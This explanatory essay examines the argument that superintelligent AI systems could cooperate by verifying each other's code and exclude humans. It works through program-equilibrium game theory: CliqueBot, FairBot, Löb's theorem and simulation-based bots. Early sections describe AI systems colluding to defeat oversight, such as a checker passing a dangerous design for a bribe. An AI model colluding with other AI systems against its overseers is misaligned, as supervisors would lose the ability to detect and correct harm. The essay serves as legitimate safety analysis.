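# Would superintelligent AI systems cooperate by reading each other's code and leave humans out?

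## What does the argument claim?

The exclusion argument is that superintelligent AI systems would make verified deals with each other and leave humans out. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. A deal is verified if each party establishes, before committing, that the other will do its part. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the claim in 2022 in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a list of 43 points on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Points 34 and 35 cover worlds with more than one superintelligence.

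In point 34, Yudkowsky described a world that humanity shares with twenty superintelligences that have different goals. He wrote that this world has a "natural and obvious equilibrium", a state that no party gains by leaving on its own, in which "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". As one example of a reason, he said that humans cannot reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence. The deals he had in mind hold only because each party can work out what the others will do, so a party that cannot do this cannot join.

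Point 35 is about a safety scheme that sets AI systems against each other so that each exposes the other's misconduct. In Yudkowsky's example, one system designs nanoscale machinery and secretly wants as many staples as possible. Another checks those designs for danger and secretly wants as many paperclips as possible. Their human supervisors count on the checker having no reason to protect the designer. But the designer can adopt a policy of giving half the universe to any agent that checks its designs and lets them through, even without knowing what the checker wants. If the checker can verify this policy, it will pass the dangerous design, because half the universe is worth more to it than anything the supervisors can offer. For readers who distrust this sort of reasoning, Yudkowsky added a cruder version in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the machinery.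 The new superintelligence will divide the universe between the two systems. The checker can recognize the hidden code, but a human cannot. He concluded that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent", even while people imagine they are playing its members off against each other.

### The hope it answers

Many people hope that rival AI systems would protect humans by keeping each other in check. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Ramez Naam (2026) contrasts a world under one ultra-powerful system with a "plural" world, where almost everyone has access to powerful AI and safety comes from the resulting checks and balances. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he wishes for the whole AI community to use each other's systems to check each other's systems, and says he would change his mind if he came to believe that a model could by itself pose a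 material risk of extinction. David Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, calls this mechanism "reciprocal accountability". Brin thinks markets, courts, science and democracy all work by letting rivals find each other's errors under common rules, and that a wide enough variety of AI systems could do the same and prevent any one of them from becoming a monolith.

How the checking would work depends on who holds the AI systems and what those systems want. Michael Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, describes a version in which everyone uses a personal AI to protect their own interests. Dickens would rather pause frontier development, and treats this as a contingency plan that would not come about on its own. Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, compares a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with human interests,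 to a criminal in an otherwise law-abiding society. The other systems can contain it and shut it down, provided that enough of them are aligned and defence is at least roughly as strong as attack. Millidge also warns that competition among many systems could over time favour those that devote no resources to human welfare. According to *The Polarity Problem*, even if most superintelligences are not aligned at all, humanity might still have influence as a member of a coalition, as small states do in international relations.

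AI developers use a narrower version of the same idea in some methods for training and supervising AI, where one system argues against another or monitors it, and a human judges the result. Thane Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, explains the reasoning behind these methods before rejecting it. The reasoning is that systems that don't share our goals probably don't share each other's either, so humans can put them in situations where each must betray someone. Even by chance, the victim would be another AI about half the time, and humans can improve those odds because they design the situations.

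All of this depends on the rivals continuing to compete. Peter McCluskey made the point in *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), on the blog Bayesian Investor, in response to the Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future*. The book predicts that a variety of AI systems will reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. McCluskey observed that those checks work because politicians have only a limited ability to collude. AI systems will have better tools for cooperation. They might respect every check in their dealings with each other and still treat humans the way an unchecked government would if it had little need of them. McCluskey expected the truth to lie somewhere between Foresight's optimism and Yudkowsky's points, but could not tell which it was closer to, and called that "a fairly scary uncertainty".

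### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the commitment problem

One reason to expect the rivals to stay rivals comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. Its standard model of failed cooperation is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

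| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Either way, A gets 1 more by defecting. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Other numbers give the same result if T > R > P > S, the general condition that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Here T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector.

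It also doesn't matter whether the players are selfish. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, discuss the game in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that the payoffs already include everything a player cares about, so two completely altruistic players with different ideas of the good can face the same dilemma.

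Mutual cooperation, which most textbooks treat as the good outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, can be disastrous for a human supervisor. Duclaux and colleagues model collusion as a dilemma between two AI systems that each have something to gain by reporting the other. Reporting counts as defection and keeping quiet together counts as cooperation, so the supervisor is relying on the systems to defect.

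Talking beforehand does not solve the players' problem. A can promise to cooperate, but a player who means to defect would make the same promise, so B learns nothing from it, and defecting still yields a payoff 1 higher than cooperating. This is the commitment problem: a promise is worthless if the person making it would gain by breaking it and nobody can tell in advance who will. The problem hurts honest people too. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a used car priced at $8,000 that is worth $10,000 to the buyer if it runs and nothing if it does not. A buyer who cannot tell good cars from bad should pay only if at least 80 per cent of such cars run. Below that, even the seller of a good car cannot sell it at that price.

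People have two common remedies for the Prisoner's Dilemma. One is to have the parties meet repeatedly, so that a cheat can be punished later. Tit for Tat, a well-known strategy for repeated play, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The threat of retaliation doesn't deter a party that knows no later round is coming. Yudkowsky and Soares give the historical example of European powers, which broke treaties with Native American tribes when the tribes could no longer resist. The other remedy is an outside enforcer. If a court fines every defector more than 1, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a legal scholar and a philosopher, argue that humans and AI systems are themselves likely to end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They propose a remedy of this second kind, in which the law would let AI systems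 make contracts and hold property.

Superintelligences strong enough to ignore human courts would have no one above them to enforce a bargain. A bargain over the whole future might also well be their last, leaving them no future deals to lose by cheating. The remaining solution is to inspect each other's code, as the car buyer would like to inspect the engine.

### What "code" means for an AI system

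Yudkowsky wrote of superintelligences reasoning about each other's code, and the word "code" suggests instructions that a skilled reader could follow line by line. Current AI systems contain very little code of that kind. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* is a single file of 200 lines of Python code that trains and runs a GPT, the type of model behind modern chatbots. The file contains the design of the network, the procedure that trains it, the loop that produces new text, and a tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and turns them into numbers. Karpathy wrote that everything else in a commercial system "is just efficiency".

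Those lines don't determine how a given model will behave, because that depends on its weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies the inputs to each layer. A large model has billions of weights, and no programmer chooses their values. They start out random, and training adjusts them in a huge number of small steps so that the model's output fits the training material better. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe such systems, in the words of AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, as "grown like organisms, not engineered like machines".

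A trustworthy model and a treacherous one can run on the same short program and differ only in their weights. Reading another system's code, in the sense that matters for a deal, means predicting from its billions of weights what it will do in a new situation. An agent is *readable* to another party if that party can reliably establish its relevant future behaviour from its code, weights or record. The formal theory allows for long and messy programs, and Duclaux and colleagues count model weights as programs, along with company bylaws and national constitutions. But its best-known examples are programs of a few lines, and moving from those to a neural network is a large step. McCluskey raised two further difficulties. An AI system may contain no explicit statement of its values for others to read, and it may deceive them about which code it is running and on what data.

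### The argument in five steps

Yudkowsky makes his two points in a few sentences each and leaves much of the reasoning unstated. The full reasoning has five steps.

1. **Agents that can read each other can make binding deals.** Suppose A cooperates only after establishing that B will cooperate with it. B can then no longer collect 3 by defecting, because a B that defects is one that A would have seen through, and the most B can get that way is 0. Cooperation brings 2. Game theorists have proved results of this kind for simple programs, under the name program equilibrium.

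2. **Superintelligences could read each other well enough.** This is a claim about real systems with learned weights. Yudkowsky did not ask for perfect insight, since he allowed for reasoning about "probability distributions over" each other's code, in other words about what the code probably is. Ruthenis adds that superintelligences would probably have worked out how to write down their own values exactly, which would let them build a common successor that serves a weighted mix of those values and hand their resources over to it.

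3. **They would agree on a deal.** Being able to keep an agreement does not settle which agreement to make. The deal that McCluskey takes Yudkowsky to expect gives each system at least as much of what it values as it could have won by fighting, and many different divisions may meet that standard. The deal also has to be one that works against humans, which Eric Drexler, who thinks that designers can readily avoid collusion among superintelligent systems, does not expect.

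4. **Humans could not join the deal, directly or through others.** The direct way is closed if humans cannot read a superintelligence, and on that ground Soares argues that people cannot trade with one. The indirect way would be for some AI system to vouch for humanity or to lend it the means of verification. Ruthenis sees no reason why one would, because every new signatory takes a share. If twenty systems divide everything equally, each has 5 per cent, and a twenty-first party on equal terms would bring that down to about 4.8.

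5. **Those outside the deal would lose what they have.** Staying out of a treaty is often harmless. For exclusion to be a catastrophe, the parties inside must want something that the outsiders hold, such as land, energy or the materials of the planet, and must be able to take it. McCluskey offers a milder picture as well. Cats do rather well out of humans, who feed them and pay for their medical care, yet humans also cooperate to have cats spayed, and cats have no say in it.

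Some versions of the argument omit the first two steps. Ruthenis finds code-reading plausible but unnecessary, and thinks it is enough that the powerful parties can talk to each other faster and in more detail than to anyone weaker. The essay's example is a pre-industrial tribe that tries to profit from the rivalry between two colonising nations. The nations hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, and the tribe's offer to help one against the other is sensible. But the nations meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe. At those meetings, the nation that received the offer uses it to bargain, and the other nation learns of it and makes a better offer.

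## How can reading each other's code make cooperation stable?

The first step of the exclusion argument, that agents able to read each other's code can make binding deals, rests on a result about computer programs. In a *program game*, each player of an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, writes a program to choose their action. Each program receives the text of the other player's program as input and outputs the action its owner takes. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) treats this as two games. The programs' designers play the higher game by choosing programs, and the programs play the lower one by choosing actions.

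Suppose A submits a program p and B submits a program q. Write p(q) for the action that p outputs after reading q, and q(p) for the action that q outputs after reading p. These two actions are the outcome, and the payoff table of the Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player's payoff. Call A's payoff a(p, q) and B's payoff b(p, q). The pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could have gained by submitting something else while the other player's program stayed the same:

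- a(p′, q) ≤ a(p, q) for every program p′ that A could have submitted, and
- b(p, q′) ≤ b(p, q) for every program q′ that B could have submitted.

When A replaces p with p′, A's action may change, and so may B's, because B's program now reads p′ instead of p. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, only A's action changes, so A always does better by defecting.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

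The term comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which also contains the simplest example. Two programmers each submit a program to a shared computer, and each program decides whether to open its programmer's private disk space to public use. Both programmers are better off if both spaces are open than if neither is, but each does best by keeping their own closed while the other's is open. Tennenholtz has both submit this program: if the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate; otherwise, defect. Duclaux and colleagues call it CliqueBot.

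CliqueBot compares its opponent's text with its own, letter by letter, without reasoning about what the opponent will do. It can do this because a program is a file as well as a set of instructions. The table shows the payoffs, with A's first, when each player can submit a program that always cooperates, a program that always defects, or CliqueBot.

| | B: CliqueBot | B: always cooperate | B: always defect |
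|---|---|---|---|
| **A: CliqueBot** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: always cooperate** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A: always defect** | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If A submits any other program, the texts no longer match and B's CliqueBot defects. A then gets 0 if its new program defects or −1 if it cooperates, both worse than 2. The same is true for B, so two copies of CliqueBot are a program equilibrium. Cooperation is stable even though the players meet only once, so they can't punish cheating in a later round, and there is no court to fine a cheat.

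Tennenholtz's proof requires every program to stop and output an action. The programming language in the paper has no loops, so a program cannot run forever. A player who submits a faulty program gets a payoff lower than any in the table.

### Howard, Rubinstein and the program that recognises itself

Tennenholtz's language has a built-in term for a program's own text. Without one, it is not obvious that CliqueBot can exist, because a program that stored its complete text would have to store the stored copy too, and so on without end. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had already solved this problem with a program whose first half is a list of instructions and whose second half is the same list stored as data. The instructions check that the other program begins with the stored list and then repeats it as data. Only an identical program passes both checks. Howard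 printed a working version in BASIC, with 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines of data and a closing line.

Howard wanted to make sense of an older argument for cooperating. Anatol Rapoport had suggested in 1966 that two fully rational players in the same position must reach the same decision, so each should choose as if choosing for both. Most players find this hard to accept because nothing seems to connect one player's choice to the other's. In Howard's version, the programs provide that connection. He imagined a tournament in which five copies of the self-recognising program, which he called MIRROR, and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. Howard's payoffs give 1 for mutual defection instead of 0. Each MIRROR gets 2 from each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Each defector gets 1 from each of its nine opponents,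 for a total of 9.

As the article went to press, Howard learned that R. Preston McAfee had independently found the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper. Rubinstein (1998) restated the result in terms of equilibrium in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. If players choose machines instead of actions, it is an equilibrium for both to choose the self-recognising machine, and the two copies then cooperate.

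Rubinstein also compared three reasons a player might give for cooperating. If both players follow the rule "I cooperate if and only if my opponent does," they could either both cooperate or both defect, and the rule doesn't settle which. "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect" requires a player to know the opponent's intentions, which depend in turn on the player's own action. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" avoids both problems because a machine can check whether the opponent is like it.

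### Commitment and conditionality

CliqueBot commits its owner to a course of action, and it makes that course depend on the other player's program. Cooperation needs both.

If A isn't committed to running the program it shows B, it can show CliqueBot, wait for B to submit CliqueBot, and then secretly substitute a program that always defects. B's program has already compared the texts and cooperates, so A gets 3 and B gets −1. B can foresee this and can play the same trick, so the inspection is worthless to both. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general form of this for games in which each player can always replace their program with one that takes any action they like and looks the same to the opponent. As long as no player picks a program at random, the outcomes of the program game's equilibria are exactly those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

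Committing to the text of a program may not be enough to make cooperation stable. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) gives the example of two cars that meet at an intersection, read each other's programs and act on a shared signal. An owner who modified the car to misread that signal might do better than one who did not. The paper concludes that the players also need some commitment to the form of the game itself. In Tennenholtz's model, the shared computer provides this commitment. Neither player controls it, and it runs exactly the programs they submitted and gives each program the true text of the other. Superintelligences without a common authority would need a substitute for that computer, such as attestation, which is evidence of which program is actually running.

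If A can commit to an action but can't make it conditional on what B does, B still does better by defecting, whichever action A commits to. A therefore gains nothing from even a binding promise to cooperate. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) reviews the formal work on such commitments, in which players publicly give up some of their options. In some games this leads to better results for everyone, because a player can give up a threat that was keeping others from cooperating, but it never leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

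More information alone does not help either. Dafoe and colleagues (2020) point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma already have full information about the game, so better understanding and communication do not resolve it. But the dilemma disappears if A can commit to cooperate exactly when B does, because B then gets 2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting.

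Only one side has to make that commitment. Howard described a program on a fast computer that always has time to work out what a slower program will do and then does the same. The slow program cannot predict what the fast one will do, but it can hold a copy of the fast program's text, recognise it and cooperate, which is the best it can do against such an opponent. The fast programs in Howard's example end up with the highest scores because slow programs of different types do not cooperate with each other, but the slow programs still get the full payoff for mutual cooperation from every fast one they meet. So the mathematics works for parties of unequal ability, as long as the weaker one has some way to know what the stronger one has committed to.

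People also make conditional commitments, mostly with the help of institutions. A contract binds each party only if the other is bound too. Dafoe and colleagues cite the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives an example closer to the exclusion argument. Shops that guarantee to match any competitor's price can all charge what a monopolist would, even though they appear to be competing for customers. A shop that cuts its price gains no customers from its rivals, because they automatically match the cut. The commitments let the sellers cooperate, and the customers, who are not party to them, pay higher prices.

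### Mutual defection remains an equilibrium

The bottom right cell of the table above is also a program equilibrium. If B submits a program that always defects, no program of A's can get more than 0, so A loses nothing by submitting the same program. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of actions is an equilibrium of the ordinary game, then two programs that simply play those actions, without looking at their input, are a program equilibrium. Reading code therefore adds equilibria to the game without removing the old ones. The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable once the players have reached it, but not whether they will reach it.

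If players could choose only among the three programs in the table, CliqueBot would be the easy choice, because it does as well as constant defection against the other two programs and better against a copy of itself. But real players choose among an unlimited number of texts, and CliqueBot can be written in many ways. If A submits one version and B another, both programs defect and both players get 0, even though each meant to cooperate. This coordination problem is milder than the problem they started with, because they can solve it by talking beforehand. Once they have agreed on a text, neither gains by submitting anything else.

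Agents may fail to learn cooperation by trial and error. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which agents that could see into each other learned from their payoffs by reinforcement learning but did not converge on cooperation.

### The weakness of exact matching

The main defect of the self-recognising program, which Howard saw at once, is that it does not recognise slightly altered copies of itself. If someone copies it, adds a few spaces to one line and changes the stored data to match, the new program recognises its own copies but not the original. A population of such programs splits into types that cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else, "although the differences between types are minute". Renaming a variable or rewriting the program in another language has the same effect. Oesterheld (2022), in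 *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that CliqueBot also fails to cooperate with four other programs from the literature that all cooperate with one another.

Howard suggested ways to loosen the test. Two programs could compare only the parts of their code that handle the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperate even if the rest differed. Or two different programs could each be written to recognise the other. Both methods still require the designers to settle on particular pieces of text in advance.

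This limits how far CliqueBot can support the exclusion argument, which concerns superintelligences with different goals. Two such systems can both submit CliqueBot, because its code contains no reference to payoffs, but only if they can hand the decision over to a short program and be bound by it. If each has to read the other system itself, the text to compare is billions of weights, and systems with different goals will have different weights. An exact comparison would then only confirm what both systems already knew, that they are not copies of each other.

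The players care whether the other program will cooperate, and many different texts produce the same behaviour. A program could instead cooperate with any program that behaves as it does, but van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, explain that this rule can't be carried out in full, because no general method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. Particular programs can be much easier to judge. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 87.6 per cent of the original programs. It still answered correctly for 84.2 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, a change that would stop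 CliqueBot from recognising a copy of itself.

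## How can programs written differently come to trust each other?

Exact matching fails if two programmers write CliqueBot differently, and looser tests of the text are easy to fool. On episode *49* of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld recalled an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. As far as he remembered, the winner included those words in its code but defected anyway.

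A better test is based on what the opponent will do. A program can predict this by reasoning about the opponent's code or by running it, and researchers have designed cooperative programs that use each method.

### FairBot and the apparent regress

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2014) studied FairBot, a program that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Peano Arithmetic can express facts about programs because a program is text, and any text can be encoded as a number.

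FairBot never gets −1, the payoff for cooperating against a defector, because it cooperates only if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. If the axioms are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true, the opponent then does cooperate.

When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, but this outcome is hard to predict. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Neither is programmed to go first, so it seems that both searches for a proof must fail and both bots must defect. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science, using a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 per cent predicted defection. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, had earlier asked dozens of mathematicians and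 computer scientists. All of them either predicted defection or reached the right answer by an invalid argument, such as that the bots will cooperate because it would be better for them.

### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ P for "the axioms prove P", and □P for the arithmetical statement that a proof of P exists. Löb's theorem is:

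If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

In words, if the axioms prove that P is true if it is provable, then they prove P itself.

According to the theorem, sound axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when they also prove P. This is odd, because we would expect them to be able to prove it for every P. For example, if the axioms proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", they would also prove 0 = 1. Consistent axioms therefore can't prove that they will never prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

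Löb's theorem is easier to accept for statements that become true because someone has proved them. Critch and colleagues cite a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure whose success depends on the patient's belief in it. A patient who reasons as a proof system does, and who accepts that believing in the cure would make it work, can conclude by the theorem that it will work.

The proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself. Logicians can construct Ψ so that it is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P", or in symbols Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P). The following argument can then be made from the axioms.

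1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Then "if Ψ is provable, then P" is also provable, because it is equivalent to Ψ. So is "Ψ is provable", because one can check a proof of Ψ line by line. Together these give a proof of P. So □Ψ → □P.
2. The theorem assumes that □P → P. So □Ψ → P.
3. But □Ψ → P is equivalent to Ψ, so steps 1 and 2 are a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ now has a proof, □Ψ is true, and step 2 gives P.

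### Why two FairBots cooperate

Take two FairBots whose code may differ. Let A be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and B the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. The bots are designed so that A is true exactly when B is provable, and B is true exactly when A is provable. Barasz and colleagues reason as follows.

1. From the code of the bots, □B → A and □A → B.
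2. So if both statements are provable, both are true: (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each: □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ A ∧ B.

So there is a proof that each bot cooperates. Each bot finds the proof about the other and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft.

The same reasoning does not show that both bots defect, because finding a proof never makes FairBot defect. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects only if it finds no such proof.

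The argument does not depend on how the programmers wrote the bots. The bots can use different programming languages, and even different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms can prove everything in some common core strong enough for the argument. In an extreme example from Barasz and colleagues, two bots cooperate even though one's axioms include the claim that Peano Arithmetic is consistent and the other's include the claim that it is inconsistent.

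Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium. A player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot gets 0, because FairBot then finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. A player who switches to one that cooperates gets at most 2, which FairBot already earns. This holds even in Critch's example, where two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time, so that neither printout can affect the other. A bot can't gain by changing its answer at the last moment, because a program that would do so is not FairBot, and its opponent would have found no proof that it cooperates.

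Barasz and colleagues wrote that their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Their model assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the computations might be far too long to carry out.

### A limit on proof length

FairBot as described can't be run as a real program, because if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, it searches forever and never defects. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") solves this by limiting the length of the proofs it considers. It checks every text of up to k characters and defects if none of them proves that its opponent cooperates. Like FairBot, it never cooperates with a defector, whatever the value of k.

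However, DupocBot can fail to cooperate if its budget is too small. If k is 10, it defects even against a program that always cooperates, because no proof that the program will cooperate fits into ten characters. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, would be more than enough to prove the equally simple fact that an always-defecting program will defect.

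Löb's theorem doesn't settle what two DupocBots do, because it doesn't limit the length of the proof. Critch proved a version that limits it. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters". If the axioms prove that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then they also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. Duclaux and colleagues state the theorem in a form where each of these proofs of p(k) has at most k characters. Now let p(k) be the statement that DupocBot with budget k cooperates with its copy. If there is a proof of p(k) within the budget, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so □ₖp(k) → p(k) is true for every k. Therefore, two DupocBots with a large enough budget both cooperate.

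The budget has to be large because the proof has a certain minimum length. A single general argument of fixed length covers all values of k. Applying it to a particular k requires writing k down, which takes a number of digits proportional to the logarithm of k. The budget grows much faster than this, so the proof fits for every k above some threshold. The theorem shows that this threshold exists but doesn't give its value.

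The argument also works only if the proof system can confirm its own proofs without making them too much longer. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length needed to confirm a proof is proportional to the length of the proof itself. Duclaux and colleagues worked with a fully specified system and proved a much looser limit, a polynomial of degree 16, which they showed is enough.

Critch's result also covers programs with different code and different budgets. Each program must cooperate whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent does. The proof can be as long as the program's budget plus an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code, since longer programs take longer to reason about. If both budgets are large enough, any two such programs cooperate.

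The programs also don't need to prove that cooperation is certain. Critch and colleagues describe a variant that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. With a large enough budget and a q of at least 0.5, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.99, that is at least 0.98.

Running time is a more serious problem. DupocBot goes through all texts in alphabetical order, and with 100 possible characters there are 10²⁰ texts of length ten. Duclaux and colleagues prove theorems about what such programs do, because running the searches is impractical. But the order of the search doesn't affect the result. Critch and colleagues note that if both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. They conjecture that with a better search method, an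 ordinary computer could run DupocBot against itself.

Critch and colleagues also consider whether the result applies to agents that don't use formal logic. For it to apply, they think an agent needs a language for its beliefs that can express numbers and computations, a way to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and the ability to represent those derivations and how much effort they take. They regard these as features of general intelligence, so superintelligences would presumably have them, though that doesn't establish what one superintelligence could prove about another.

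### Running the opponent

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will output. It can still be possible to run the network and observe its output. A program could therefore simulate how its opponent would play against it and copy the opponent's move. But when two such programs meet, A runs B, which runs A, and so on without end, so neither reaches a decision.

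*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simple remedy. Its proposed program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld compares the program to Tit for Tat, which copies the opponent's move from the previous round instead of from a simulation. Later work calls the program ε-grounded FairBot, or GroundedFairBot.

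When two GroundedFairBots meet, each program in the chain of simulations ends it with probability e. The chance that the chain is still going after n programs is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the process halts with probability 1. If e is 0.1, the chain contains ten programs on average, and only about one chain in 200 runs past 50. The last program cooperates, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on back up the chain, so both players cooperate.

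To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose B submits GroundedFairBot and A submits some other program, which cooperates against it with probability p. B's program cooperates immediately with probability e and otherwise copies A's, so overall it cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p. With the standard payoffs, A gains 3 if B cooperates and loses 1 if A cooperates, whatever the other player does. A's expected payoff is therefore

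3[e + (1 − e)p] − p = 3e + (2 − 3e)p.

If e is less than 2/3, this increases with p, so A does best by always cooperating, which yields 2. If e is exactly 2/3, A gets 2 whatever it does. If e is greater than 2/3, A does better by defecting, because B's program so often cooperates without checking. So mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when e is greater than zero and at most 2/3.

The calculation depends on A's program behaving the same way in the simulation as in the real game. In a program game it must, because both times it receives the opponent's code and fresh random numbers.

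Unlike DupocBot, GroundedFairBot can lose to a defector. If e is 0.1 and GroundedFairBot plays a program that always defects, the defector's owner earns an average of 0.3 and GroundedFairBot's owner loses an average of 0.1. The defector's owner would have earned 2 by cooperating.

### Do the two kinds of program cooperate with each other?

Unlike two versions of CliqueBot, GroundedFairBot and DupocBot cooperate with each other even though they decide in completely different ways. Oesterheld proved this in the 2022 note on compatibility. Let G be the statement that GroundedFairBot cooperates with DupocBot. If G is provable, DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates. GroundedFairBot then cooperates too, because it either cooperates immediately or copies DupocBot. So □G → G, and by Löb's theorem G is true.

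The note covers two more programs that use proofs. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid cooperating with unconditional cooperators. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. GroundedFairBot fails the second condition because, with probability e, it cooperates whatever its opponent does. Oesterheld therefore relaxed the condition to require only that the opponent defect against the constant defector with some minimum probability, no more than 1 − e. With this change, any two of the four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. The note's proofs of these results ignore the limit on how long the programs' own proofs can be.

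This matters for the exclusion argument because it means the designers of two systems don't have to agree in advance on a program's exact text, or even on a method. But each must choose a suitable kind of program, and there is no general definition of which kinds are suitable. Oesterheld told Filan that robustness in this field is an intuitive notion nobody has formalised, and that a game theorist who saw the work at a conference found this strange. The evidence that cooperation is robust is a growing list of particular programs that cooperate with each other.

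### More than two players

Yudkowsky's scenario has twenty superintelligences, and simulation becomes harder with more than two players. If a program has two opponents and simulates both with probability 1 − e, each simulation starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. If e is below one half, this average is more than one, so the simulations can multiply without end.

Simulating one opponent at random avoids the explosion but can leave a program unable to tell who is to blame. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three players each get 6 if all cooperate. Player 2 can get 11 by defecting, and still gets 8 if only player 1 or only player 3 retaliates. Defecting is a mistake only if both retaliate, which reduces player 2's payoff to 5. Player 3 faces the same temptation, and player 1 can punish only one of them at a time. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and finds that it defects, player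 2 may have cheated, or it may have been retaliating against player 3.

Cooper and colleagues designed programs that simulate all the programs in the game and still halt. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one smaller than a threshold, e. The count is the program's round in an imaginary repeated game. In round 0, the program acts without simulating any of them. In any later round, it simulates them all and gives them shortened versions of the sequence, which put them in earlier rounds. Every chain of simulations therefore reaches round 0 and stops.

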